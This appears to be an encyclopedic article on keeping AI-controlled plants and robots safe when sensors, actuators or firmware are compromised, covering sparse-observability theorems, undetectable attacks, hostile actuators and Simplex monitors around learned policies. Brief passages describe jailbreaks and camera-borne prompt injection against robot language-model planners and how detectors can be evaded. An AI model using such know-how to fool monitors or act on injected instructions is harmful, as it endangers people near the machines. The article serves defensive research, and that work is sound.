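# Safe control by AI when sensors, actuators and firmware cannot be trusted

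## The control loop and where it can be compromised

Safe control under compromise means keeping a machine or an industrial process within safe limits when some of the devices that measure it, move it or carry its data give false information or ignore commands. The problem belongs to both control engineering and computer security, and it arises in power stations, waterworks, aircraft, cars and robots. It is older than modern AI, since a hand-written controller also depends on its sensors, but it has gained a new aspect as companies use trained models as controllers.

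The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published in 2023 by the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes the basic control loop. Operational technology means programmable systems that act on the physical world. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller calculates a command from the measurement and a target value, called the set point. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or pump, carries out the command, which changes the physical process. The sensor then measures again and the loop repeats, with each cycle taking from milliseconds to minutes.

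The controller works in two steps. It first estimates the current state of the process from present and past readings and, usually, a model of how the process behaves. It then applies a policy, the rule that turns this state estimate into a command. An AI policy, or learned policy, is a controller trained to map sensor readings to commands. In many such policies, the state estimate is mixed with everything else inside the network, so no one can look it up as a separate number.

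### A water tank

A tank of water is simple enough to follow through every step. Suppose its floor measures 20 square metres and water spills over the rim at 5.0 metres. Three sensors report the level. One pump fills the tank, at up to 1 cubic metre a minute, while the town draws water off. A learned controller sets the pump's speed once a minute. If h is the level in metres, u the volume pumped in that minute and d the volume drawn off, the next level is

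h + (u − d) / 20.

With the level at 4.4 metres, the pump at full speed and a draw-off of 0.4 cubic metres a minute, the water rises 3 centimetres a minute and reaches the rim in 20 minutes. Given the correct reading of 4.4, a sensible policy slows the pump well before then. Given a false reading of 3.0, the same policy keeps pumping, even though nothing in the controller has broken, because it ought to pump at 3.0 metres. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, makes the general point that the loop includes physical actuation and feedback from the environment, so physical dynamics can amplify an error before anything corrects it. A vision model that is harmless when it labels photographs may be hazardous when it steers a motor.

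The tank example also shows the difference between safety and completing the task. The task is to supply the town, preferably using cheap night-time electricity. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that the water level never exceeds 5.0 metres. A controller that never turns the pump on is safe by this measure but useless, while one that meets all demand at the lowest cost but once lets the tank overflow has done its task well and failed on safety. A real utility would also treat an empty tank as a danger, partly because fire hydrants need water, but one limit is enough for this example. Feng and colleagues use the word safety more broadly, for a system that remains controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent under both faults and attacks. The narrow sense is easier to check because it only requires measuring the water level.

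### What a learned policy adds

The learned pump controller is a small example. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 10 November 2026) presents what Google DeepMind calls its most capable vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots running it on Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with 96% success, in a project still at the proof-of-concept stage. A second model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Many humanoids similarly use one model to plan and another to turn the plan into low-level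 commands, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports. In the control loop, the planner supplies something like a set point, and the vision-language-action model takes the place of the pump controller.

The 96% figure measures task success. It does not show whether the other 4% were dropped brackets or something worse, and it comes from robots whose cameras and motors, as far as anyone has reported, were working properly. The launch also included a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine one. This benchmark covers bad instructions, not unreliable cameras, and EconoTimes notes that Google DeepMind does not offer it as a broad measure of robot safety. The company built its models to detect people walking into a robot's workspace and stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly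 advancing AI and robotics* adds that "this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

One reason there is no guarantee is that the input can be too large to test exhaustively. If each of the tank's three sensors reports to the nearest centimetre between 0 and 5 metres, there are 501 possible values for each and about 126 million combinations. A computer can run a small policy on all of them and list the resulting commands. But the number of possible colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than two million digits. Testers can only sample these images, and an attacker can search for failures outside the sample. The other reason is that people can read and debate a rule such as "stop the pump above 4.5 metres", but a trained network is a very long list of numbers that contains no such rule.

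Rich inputs also widen the range of what a false input can do. A falsified level gauge only gives a wrong number, but a camera can pick up written words that a language model later in the loop may take for an instruction. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces this route from image to instruction in a threat model of a ground robot whose planner is a cloud-hosted language model. The paper treats the language model as an untrusted advisor and never assumes that its output is safe. It finds that the architecture has no independent check on meaning between a user's request and the command that reaches the actuators.

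A camera pointed at the rim of the tank may show water running down the wall while all three level sensors report 3.0 metres, and a controller that takes in images could in principle detect the discrepancy. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained policies use such discrepancies.

Engineers who doubt a policy often add a simpler safeguard around it. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor switches from the unverified controller to a simple verified one when the system nears danger. A safety filter changes a proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system within safe limits. However, both rely on sensor readings to determine how close the system is to danger.

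### Three kinds of compromise

An intact sensor can receive a false physical signal. For example, an ultrasonic level gauge times an echo from the water's surface, so an echo from somewhere else gives a wrong level even though the gauge is working as designed. Making a sensor report something false, whether with a physical signal like this or by altering its data, is called sensor spoofing. Encrypting or signing the gauge's messages does not protect against a false physical signal, because the reading is already wrong before the message is encrypted or signed.

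Whoever changes a device's firmware, the stored software that runs its hardware, can also make the device report any level, including a plausible one. Whoever controls the data link can do the same to a healthy gauge's messages on their way to the controller. Signing the messages defeats tampering on the link, but a device with false firmware may well hold the signing key. Remote attestation, a procedure by which a device proves to another machine which software it is running, addresses that gap.

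The third possibility is that an actuator, at the other end of the loop, fails to carry out a command or falsely reports that it has. Suppose the controller orders the pump to stop, but the pump keeps running and reports that it has stopped. If the level sensors are accurate, the fault soon becomes apparent because the water keeps rising when the model of the tank predicts that it should be falling. The difference between the model's prediction and the sensor reading is called the residual, and here it grows by 5 centimetres every minute. But unless the controller has another way to act, such as a drain valve or a breaker on the pump's power supply, it may be unable to stop the tank from overflowing even if it can estimate the level accurately.

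Nagaraja and colleagues draw similar distinctions for their robot. They separate attackers who manipulate the scene in front of a camera, with a printed patch or projected light, from those who insert hardware between the sensor and the onboard computer and those who alter network traffic. They leave out attackers who begin with privileged access to the system's software, so their analysis does not cover the hardest case, a robot that arrives with compromised firmware. This exclusion is a reasonable way to keep a threat model manageable.

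Combinations are worse than any of these alone. Suppose the pump runs while reporting that it has stopped, and all three level sensors hold at 4.4 metres. A healthy tank with its pump off and nobody drawing water would produce the same records. No controller, however capable or well trained, can tell the two tanks apart from those records alone. Theorists therefore ask how many uncompromised sensors are enough to work out a system's state. Their central concept is sparse observability, which means that the state can still be worked out no matter which sensors are removed, up to a given number.

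### Faults, attacks and the attack budget

Sensors also fail without being attacked, as when a float sticks or a lens gets dirty. Random faults are usually treated as safety problems and deliberate acts as security problems. Feng and colleagues, who note that Chinese has one word for both safety and security, think this division is becoming harder to maintain for robots. For example, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and an attacker's pulse can cause the same misperception and the same collision as a chance reflection. Spoofing a lidar is therefore both a security incident and a safety incident.

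Faults and attacks may have similar consequences, but their likelihood has to be calculated differently. Suppose each of the tank's three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that two or more fail on the same day is about 3 in a million, so the controller can reasonably use the middle of the three readings. An attack can break that independence. If the sensors are the same model with the same firmware flaw, an attacker who can alter one can alter all of them at once, at a time of their choosing. NIST notes that designers of the networks that run pipelines and power grids usually build in a good deal of redundancy against faults, but that this may not be enough against a malicious attack.

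Analyses of attacks replace the probability of failure with an attack budget, the largest number of sensors or actuators assumed to be under an attacker's control. With three sensors and a budget of one, the middle reading is always sound, because it either comes from an uncompromised sensor or lies between the readings of two uncompromised sensors. With a budget of two, the attacker can set the middle reading to any value. The budget is an assumption that nobody can determine by examining the equipment. Much of the dispute about any guarantee in this field is, or should be, about whether its budget is plausible for a particular plant.

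### The equipment around the loop

In a real waterworks, the learned controller would probably send set points to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. It would rarely be wired directly to the pump. At an outlying site, a remote terminal unit does a similar job and also exchanges readings and commands with a distant control centre, which may request new data every few seconds or once a minute. Staff use the operator screen, or human-machine interface, to see the state of the process and change set points.

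If all three level sensors feed one PLC, an attacker who alters the PLC's program has in effect altered all three sensors, the pump, and what the operator screen shows about them. It is therefore wrong to assume that an attacker of this plant can compromise only one sensor. Assuming one compromised device might be accurate, but the tank has no second device to compare the PLC with.

A safety instrumented system is a separate industrial controller whose only task is to shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators. On the tank, it might cut the pump's power at 4.8 metres, four minutes before the tank would overflow at the fastest possible rise, whatever the learned controller ordered. NIST reports that such systems are typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes; a small water tank might have only a float switch. Engineers traditionally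 kept safety systems physically separate from the rest of the control system, and many still do. Some newer designs let the two exchange data, which helps operators but also gives an intruder a possible path between them. Even a physically separate safety system is vulnerable if it has only one level sensor, because it depends on that sensor's readings being correct.

### Kinds of evidence

The kinds of public evidence on whether a controller can stay safe in these conditions differ greatly in scope. Mathematical proofs cover the most. A theorem about an attack budget of one covers every attack within that budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it cannot establish that a given plant has the physics, timing or attack budget the theorem assumes.

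Field tests of sensor spoofing on real devices can show that a certain signal misleads a certain sensor at a certain distance, which is often enough to refute the claim that it could never happen outside a laboratory. They are poor evidence of how often such attacks happen, and a failed attempt proves little, since a better-equipped attacker may succeed. Similarly, experiments on learned robot policies can show that a slightly altered image makes a policy fail, but not that a policy will withstand alterations the testers didn't try. Many of these experiments also measure task success, but a robot can fail at its task and still be safe.

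Testbeds, small working plants built for research, let investigators stage attacks and measure how quickly a detector responds and how often it raises false alarms. But the same people commonly choose the attacks and tune the detector, and a scale model encounters fewer unusual conditions than a real waterworks. Firmware audits can prove that a particular product has a vulnerability, but it takes further work to establish whether anyone has exploited it or could use it to cause physical damage. Prototypes of attestation, in which a device proves which software it is running, measure the overhead of that proof, but even the strongest attestation result does not protect a sensor from a false echo.

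Investigations of industrial incidents are the only evidence that involves real attackers and real damage. There are few of them, victims and governments decide how much to publish, and an attack mistaken for a breakdown may never be recorded, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often attacks occur. The older cases also involve conventional controllers. Their implications for a plant run by a learned policy must be inferred, and the inference is weakest where the policy differs most from the program it replaced.

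## What has been proved about untrusted sensors and actuators

Most proofs about false sensors concern linear models, which are simple enough for theorists to settle the main questions completely. A linear model describes a machine or process by its state x, the list of numbers that determines what happens next, and by two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

In the first equation, the matrix A turns the present state into the next one, and B adds the effect of the commands u. In the second, y holds the sensor readings, and C gives what each sensor would report in a given state if it were not compromised. The term e is whatever an attacker adds to the readings. It is zero for every uncompromised sensor and can take any value at any time for a compromised one. The controller has no list of which sensors are compromised.

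For the water tank, the state is a single number, the level. A is 1 because the level stays the same when no water enters or leaves. B is 1/20, as in the tank's equation. If the controller knows the draw-off, u is the volume pumped minus the volume drawn off. C is a column of three 1s, one for each gauge.

A system is observable if the readings over some period, together with the known commands, fit only one state. One trustworthy level gauge is enough to make the tank observable. This holds even if the draw-off is steady but unknown, so that the state includes both the level and the draw-off. Two gauge readings a minute apart give the level and its rate of change, and subtracting that rate from the pump's known rate gives the draw-off. A flow meter on the outlet pipe would not be enough on its own, because it measures the draw-off but gives no information about the level, however long it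 runs.

### Sparse observability

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) defines a system as k-sparse observable if it stays observable no matter which k sensors are removed. The central theorem of the field is that, if at most s sensors give false readings and the rest are free of noise, a controller can recover the exact state if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) credits this result to Fawzi and colleagues.

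The tank example shows where the factor of two comes from. If three gauges read 2.0, 2.0 and 4.8 metres and at most one is false, the level must be 2.0 metres, because the two gauges that agree cannot both be false. If one of those two gauges is removed, the remaining readings are 2.0 and 4.8. The level could be 2.0 metres, or it could be 4.8 metres, which is 20 centimetres from overflowing, and the controller cannot tell from the readings which gauge is false. With three gauges, removing any two leaves one, which is enough to observe the level, so the tank is 2-sparse observable and can tolerate one false gauge. A tank with only two gauges does not meet this condition, because removing two leaves none.

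The general proof is similar. Suppose two different states both explain the readings, each on the assumption that some s sensors are false. At most 2s sensors are false under one explanation or the other, and the rest are correct under both. If the system is 2s-sparse observable, those remaining readings fit only one state, so the two states must be the same. For the converse, suppose removing some 2s sensors leaves the system unobservable. Then two different states can produce the same readings from the remaining sensors. If half of the removed sensors give readings that fit one state and half give readings that fit the other, each state explains all the readings with s false sensors, and no algorithm can choose between them.

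Mishra and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes follow the same arithmetic. A receiver can detect k wrong symbols in a message if any two valid messages differ in more than k places, but correcting them requires a difference of more than 2k. Similarly, k-sparse observability is enough to detect that something is wrong when k sensors are false. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses this weaker condition to detect attacks on a controller that works with encrypted readings. The tank with two gauges satisfies it, since readings of 2.0 and 4.8 prove that one gauge is false. Keeping a system safe when several states are plausible is a separate problem from recovering its state. The tank's controller can stop the pump whenever either gauge reads high, without knowing which gauge to believe.

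The number of sensors matters less than what they measure. Suppose the tank with an unknown draw-off has two level gauges and the outlet flow meter. Removing both gauges leaves only the flow meter, which is not enough to work out the level. A controller can therefore detect one false gauge but cannot correct for it, even though the earlier tank that allowed correction also had three sensors.

If s sensors are false, at least one sensor must remain after 2s are removed, so fewer than half can be false. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) describes this limit as inherent in linear systems, so more computing power or a better algorithm cannot raise it.

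Below the ceiling, computing power does matter. A controller with 40 sensors, of which up to 5 may be false, has 658,008 possible sets of five suspects to consider. An engineer checking beforehand, case by case, that the system is 10-sparse observable would have to test about 848 million ways of removing ten sensors. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as systems grow. Mishra and colleagues and Showkatbakhsh and colleagues both use satisfiability solvers, programs that search through logical combinations and can rule out many at once. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of control problems in which only a few components are active, reports that engineers usually replace such searches with an easier approximate problem or a step-by-step heuristic. A controller that uses such a substitute needs a separate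 proof that the substitute finds the right answer.

### Attacks that leave no trace

The theorem on sparse observability covers only false readings. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, study attackers who may also interfere with the physical process. They show that a monitor cannot detect an attack exactly when there are two starting states x₁ and x₂ such that the readings from x₁ under attack equal the readings from x₂ without one, at every moment. The tank with a secretly running pump and three gauges stuck at 4.4 metres meets this condition.

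No monitor can catch an attack that meets the condition. But an attack that departs at any moment from every possible normal history leaves a trace, and Pasqualetti and colleagues show that leaving no trace is much harder for an attacker than passing a simple consistency check.

A static monitor compares the readings of one moment with each other and ignores how they change. No static monitor can detect an attack that affects only the physical process. If an attacker secretly runs the tank's pump and the readings from the three uncompromised gauges all rise from 4.40 to 4.45 metres, the gauges still agree. A dynamic monitor also uses the model of the tank, so it can detect the pump from the growing residual. Dynamic monitors perform better than static ones and may need fewer sensors.

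Engineers can test whether a linear system allows undetectable attacks by analysing the matrices that describe it. If two histories give identical readings, subtracting one from the other gives a third history that satisfies the same equations and has every reading at zero. Undetectable attacks therefore exist exactly when the attacked devices can keep the system moving while all the readings stay at zero. Control theorists call such motions zero dynamics. Whether they exist depends on the plant and on which devices the attacker holds, so a designer can check for them before building anything, although the number of device combinations to check again grows quickly.

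Identifying which devices are under attack is harder than detecting that some are. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some attack on k components cannot be identified if and only if some attack on at most 2k components cannot be detected. As before, the number doubles because attacks on two different groups of k components can produce the same readings.

In one popular defence, the monitor adds a small secret signal to the commands and looks for its effect in the readings. This exposes an attacker who replays old recordings, since the recordings do not contain the new signal. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* notes that the monitor must control an actuator channel to use this method. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the secret signal makes no difference in the worst case. In a linear system, the response to the signal adds to the rest of the readings, so an attack that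 is undetectable without the signal is also undetectable with it.

But these theorems assume a worst-case attacker who has the exact model, sees the full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, observe that real attackers may have partial knowledge or none, and defend the assumption of full knowledge as a benchmark. A proof that an all-knowing attacker cannot hide therefore also covers real attackers, but a proof that an undetectable attack exists does not show that any particular intruder could find it.

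Anand and colleagues also note that much of the literature assumes an attacker can alter either the sensor channels or the actuator channels but not both. They make the same assumption for most of their review because it simplifies the analysis. An attacker with full knowledge and access to both kinds of channel can stay provably undetectable. The assumption fails in a waterworks whose gauges and pump share one PLC.

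### False sensors and false actuators together

An attacker may control some sensors and some actuators but not the whole plant. For linear systems without noise, Showkatbakhsh and colleagues proved exactly when a controller can still recover the state. Their condition builds on strong observability, which means that the sensor readings alone determine the state, even when the commands that reached the process are unknown. A system is (r, s)-sparse strongly observable if the remaining readings still determine the state when any r actuators do unknown things and any s sensors are missing. A controller can recover the state despite r false actuators and s false sensors if and only if the system is (2r, 2s)-sparse strongly observable.

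In the tank with three gauges, a single accurate gauge shows the level whatever the pump is doing, so the controller can recover the level even if one gauge is false and an attacker controls every actuator. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues note that this can happen in other systems too. Recovery requires that fewer than half of the sensors be false, but depending on the system, it can be possible even when all the actuators are compromised.

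Other versions of the tank fail the theorem's condition. Suppose the draw-off is unknown again and only level gauges are installed. If the water holds steady at 4.4 metres, the pump may be supplying 0.4 cubic metres a minute to a town that uses 0.4, or the pump and the town may both be idle. The gauges cannot distinguish the two cases, so the draw-off stays unknown as long as the pump's reports are suspect. This hardly matters for preventing an overflow, because the level is known in both cases. The condition covers the whole state, but a safety limit often concerns only part of it, so a plant that fails the condition is not necessarily unsafe.

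Recovering the state may also take time, because the controller may need as many consecutive readings as there are state variables. One reading is enough for the tank's level, but a process with ten state variables and one reading a minute could leave the controller several minutes behind. That delay is acceptable for a reservoir but too long for an aircraft. Once the controller has the state, it can identify the false actuators by comparing that state with the one its commands should have produced, and this requires nothing further.

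### What measurement noise does to the guarantees

The theorems so far treat any disagreement between readings as proof of an attack, but real gauges routinely disagree without one. If at most one gauge on the tank is false and the others are accurate to within 5 centimetres, the readings might be 2.00, 2.07 and 2.12 metres. The first and third differ by 12 centimetres, which is more than two accurate gauges can, so one of them is false. If it is the third, the level is between 2.02 and 2.05 metres. If it is the first, the level is between 2.07 and 2.12 metres. The controller cannot tell from these readings which range is correct. In a tank this adds only a few centimetres of uncertainty, but in a system with less margin the two ranges might lie on opposite sides of a limit.

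Mishra and colleagues work out how accurately a controller can estimate the system's state when the noise is random and follows a bell curve. They use the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts the next state from the model and then corrects the prediction with the measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. With three gauges, one of them false, they run a filter on each pair and look for a pair whose readings, over a long enough period, are consistent with that pair's estimates. The chosen pair may include the false gauge, but only if it does little harm. They prove that the resulting error is no larger than the worst-case error of an observer who is told which sensors are false. No method can do better, because the false sensors can always send zeros, leaving only the other sensors' readings to work with.

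This is a strong result, but it concerns the average squared error over a long period, and a tank can overflow because of a large error that lasts only a minute. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, bound the largest error at any moment. They also drop the attack budget and let every sensor be false. They assume instead that the attacker wants to avoid setting off a detector that raises an alarm when the residual is too large. The attacker can then choose any residual below the alarm threshold, and the question is how far this can push the estimate from the truth.

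The worked example is a stable system with two state variables and bounded noise, with the alarm threshold set just high enough to rule out false alarms. The error stays below 1.22 in normal operation and below 19.37 under an undetected attack, about 16 times as much. About 14.4 of the larger bound comes from the attacker's effect on the estimate, and the other 5.0 comes from ordinary disturbances that the controller can no longer correct without true measurements. So even an attacker who only cut off the true readings would raise the bound to about four times its normal value, and no choice of alarm threshold could lower it.

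In simulation, a safety filter that allowed for an error of 1.22 kept this system safe in normal operation, but an undetected attack steered it into the unsafe region. The noise in that run was random, so the attack did not depend on the worst possible disturbance. When the filter allowed for an error of 19.37, the system stayed safe. However, a filter that allows for such large errors keeps the system far from its limit even when there is no attack. Stafström and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this margin. On 100 randomly generated systems, an estimator that gave less weight to the measurements narrowed the gap between the two error bounds but usually raised the normal error. On 1,000 random systems, they could often lower the alarm threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms.

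They prove that the error under attack can stay within its normal bound only if the system is strictly stable, meaning that disturbances die away without any control. The tank's water level is not strictly stable, because a level that is 10 centimetres too high will still be too high tomorrow without control. An undetected error therefore never fades, and errors in the same direction add up. If the detector tolerates a discrepancy that shifts the estimate by 1 centimetre a minute, the estimate could be 60 centimetres wrong after an hour. For unstable systems, Stafström and colleagues propose a local controller that stabilises the process. On the tank this could be a mechanical float valve that gradually closes the inlet as the water rises, if the attacker cannot reach the valve.

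*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* points out that a recovery result can degrade gradually while the safety guarantee that depends on it fails all at once. Noise can have this effect. An estimation error that grows from 1 centimetre to 2 is a small loss of accuracy, but if the water is 1.5 centimetres from the rim, it can turn a safe decision into an overflow.

### Actuators that work against the controller

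Even with a correct estimate of the state, a controller needs working actuators to act on it. In July 2021, shortly after the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired its thrusters and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) uses this incident as the model for a kind of failure called loss of control authority, in which some actuators start producing inputs that nobody commanded, anywhere within their full range. Older theories of fault tolerance mostly consider milder failures, in which actuators jam in one position or lose strength.

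Bouvier and Ornik split the inputs into those that the controller still commands, u, and the hostile ones, w. A target state is resiliently reachable if, for every possible behaviour of w, the controller can choose a u that brings the system to the target. The controller may use what w has done so far but cannot foresee what it will do next. In the proof, the controller uses part of its strength to cancel the hostile input at each moment, and the remaining strength determines which states it can reach. If the hostile actuators can produce an effect that the others cannot cancel, the controller cannot guarantee to bring the system to rest.

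In the tank example, suppose a hostile inlet can add up to 1.5 metres of water per step and the controller has two drains that can each remove 1.0 metre. Together the drains can remove 0.5 metres more than the inlet can add, so the controller can hold or lower the level whatever the inlet does. With only one drain, the inlet can raise the level by 0.5 metres per step even when the drain is fully open, so the water can rise from 2.0 metres to the 5.0-metre limit in six steps, compared with two steps if there were no drain. Preventing an overflow with one drain requires a physical change, such as another drain or a separate shut-off for the inlet, because better software or a perfect estimate of the level would not be enough.

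Spare strength is enough to bring a system to rest only if the system's state does not grow by itself. If the state does grow, as an unstable aircraft's does, and starts too far from equilibrium, a small amount of spare strength may not be able to bring it back. Bouvier and Ornik's result for reaching any target requires that the state neither grow nor decay by itself, a condition they acknowledge most systems fail. The tank's level satisfies it.

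### The fighter jet

Bouvier and Ornik test the theory on ADMIRE, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's simulation of a fighter jet. Near Mach 0.3 at 2,000 metres, the remaining actuators can counteract the loss of any one actuator except the two for thrust vectoring, which steer the jet by deflecting its engine exhaust. Each of these two affects yaw or pitch more than all the other actuators combined.

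The jet model tends to diverge, so recovery is not guaranteed from every starting point, even where the remaining actuators can cancel the hostile one. Bouvier and Ornik can calculate a set of states that the damaged jet can certainly reach. With the right outboard elevon, a control surface on the wing, acting against the pilot, the jet could still change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians per second within 0.2 seconds. In another run, the failure started with a jolt that left the jet rolling at 0.44 radians per second, and the target of level flight came within reach after 0.16 seconds. That result comes from a two-dimensional view of a nine-dimensional set. At 0.5 radians per second the view looked much the same, but the full set no longer contained the target.

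An earlier paper, *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020), uses simpler versions of the same aircraft, which makes the arithmetic clearer. It first reduces the jet to four control surfaces: canards (small wings near the nose), two elevons and a rudder. The canards' effect on pitch is 1.65 in the model's units, and the two elevons together can produce 2.55 against it. The rudder's effect on yaw is 0.88, but the elevons can produce only 0.56 against it. Each elevon can cancel the other's roll, but this creates a pitching motion that the canards cannot counteract. In this model, the jet can therefore withstand losing control of the canards, but not of the rudder or either elevon.

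Three controllers were compared on the canard failure. One that measured the hostile input and cancelled it brought the jet to rest from a rotation of 1 radian per second on each axis. A standard feedback controller that did not measure the hostile input failed to do so. A method from robust control, which plans for the worst disturbance without measuring it, could guarantee only that the jet would end within 5.9 units of its target. The jet had started 1.7 units away, so this did not guarantee any improvement.

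The same paper shows that a system with n state variables needs at least 2n + 1 actuators to survive the loss of any one of them. This holds at least in models without natural motion and with a limit on the total effort of all actuators. For one variable the minimum is three, the same as the number of sensors needed to correct one false reading. With only two equal actuators, a hostile one can cancel the other, leaving no means of control. The four-surface jet has three state variables and would need seven actuators.

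Extra actuators are not enough if one is much stronger than the others. A third version of the jet, at Mach 0.75 and 3,000 metres, has twelve actuators for three variables but is still not resilient, because thrust vectoring is many times stronger than anything else. Bouvier and Ornik found that it became resilient when they limited the two thrust-vectoring actuators to 1.4% of their range, but the undamaged jet would then take much longer to manoeuvre. Similarly, restricting the tank's inlet pipe to less than 1.0 metre a step would make a single drain sufficient, but the tank would fill more slowly in normal operation.

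Resilient systems may also recover slowly. The 2022 paper models three offices in which a worker overrides the building's controller by opening a door and window. The rooms could still reach their target temperature, but from the given starting point it could take 2.6 times as long as normal, or 4.7 times as long if someone took over the central heating and cooling unit. In a building this delay is a nuisance, but in a chemical reactor it might be too long.

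This theory does not guarantee a safe route to the target, and Bouvier and Ornik leave the avoidance of dangerous states on the way to future work. They also assume that accurate sensors report what every actuator is doing, including the hostile ones. If false firmware reported that an open inlet valve was closed, the controller would have to infer the flow from the rising water, at least one step late. With two drains, the controller can still prevent an overflow despite a one-step delay, but it must leave more room by keeping the level at 3.5 metres or below. If the level is 4.0 metres when the inlet opens, one unnoticed step takes it to 5.5 metres, which is over the rim.

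### How well the assumptions hold

All these theorems assume that the defender has a correct model of the process. Suppose sediment and pipework reduce the tank's effective floor area from 20 to 18 square metres and nobody updates the model. Each cubic metre pumped then raises the water by 5.6 centimetres instead of 5.0, and after ten minutes of full pumping the prediction is nearly 6 centimetres off, even without an attack. To avoid false alarms, a detector must tolerate this error, so an attack whose effects stay within the tolerance can go undetected. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* credits Pajic and colleagues with extending the recovery guarantees to modelling error as well as noise, so the guarantees still hold, with a wider margin of error. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues cite work on systems whose exact model is unavailable, but in all of it the attacker can reach only the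 sensors. One of these methods learns the bounds of normal behaviour from data, which must come from a period without attacks.

How much the model matters depends on the kind of redundancy. If three gauges measure the same level, two can outvote a false third without a model. If a plant instead relies on physical relationships, for example by calculating a level from flows and pressures elsewhere, the guarantee is only as reliable as the equations that connect them.

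The argument that two explanations share all but 2s of the sensors does not use linearity, and Mishra and colleagues extend the condition to any system without noise. Linearity provides a finite test of observability and a recipe for the estimator. For nonlinear systems, theorists have to construct estimators case by case. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) does so for one class of smooth systems. As in the linear case, detection requires that the system stay observable after any q sensors are removed, and recovery requires the same for any 2q. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) shows that recovery is possible if there are more than twice as many sensors as attacks and a working estimator for every group of sensors that could remain once the attacked ones are removed.

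For hostile actuators, the assumption of linearity is harder to drop. The proof of Bouvier and Ornik's main theorem works only for linear systems, and their jet results hold only near one flight condition. Later work offers approximations for nonlinear systems. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) estimates the extra energy that a nonlinear system needs after losing control of some of its actuators. *Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) presents a control method for a limited period and simulates it on a fighter jet that has lost one input.

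The estimation theorems treat the command u as a known signal, so producing it with a neural network instead of a formula does not by itself break their assumptions. But the theorems also need a rule that gives the reading an uncompromised sensor would produce in each state, and nobody can write that rule down exactly for a camera in a busy factory. A policy that goes straight from images to motor commands may also have no separate state estimate for a secure estimator to replace.

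A plant is most likely to violate the assumption of a fixed attack budget. Mishra and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses a set of sensors once and keeps to it. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over another device is slow compared with the process. An intruder who already has access to a shared network may be able to switch targets between readings. This doesn't affect the vote among the three gauges on the tank, which uses readings from a single moment. An estimator that needs nine consecutive readings is more exposed, because an attacker who falsified one sensor at a time and switched at each reading could corrupt the readings of nine sensors over that period.

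The budget depends on what the devices have in common. Five level gauges can tolerate two false ones. If a utility buys two gauges from each of two manufacturers and one from a third, a flaw in any one manufacturer's firmware affects at most two gauges, and the theorem still applies. If it buys three from one manufacturer and two from another, a single flaw can affect three of the five, which is more than half, and the theorem no longer applies.

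## What has been proved about monitors that guard an AI controller

A policy can issue unsafe commands even when the estimate of the plant's state is correct. Engineers put monitors and filters between a policy and the actuators, and some of these have been proved to keep the plant within its limits whatever the policy orders. Most of these proofs assume that the monitor or filter receives the true state. A few recent ones drop that assumption but need other conditions instead.

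### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, a runtime monitor can hand control from an untrusted policy to a simple safe controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the architecture's inventors wanted a way to try out complex new controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous. In each cycle, the policy proposes a command and the monitor checks the state. If the state is well inside the limits, the policy's command goes to the actuators. Near the limits, the monitor disconnects the policy and the safe controller takes over, often just to bring the machine to a halt. The monitor reconnects the policy once the state is safe again. Designers can leave a gap between the thresholds for disconnecting and reconnecting, because rapid switching can make a plant unstable.

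On the tank, the safe controller only has to shut off the pump. Say the pump takes two minutes to wind down, which in the worst case adds another 10 centimetres of water. At 4.95 metres the tank has not overflowed yet, but it will, because the safe controller can prevent an overflow only from 4.90 metres or below. The monitor checks once a minute and the water can rise 5 centimetres between checks, so it has to switch as soon as the level passes 4.85 metres. Yasser Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes confusing the safe states with the recoverable ones as a common error, and a monitor that makes this error switches too late.

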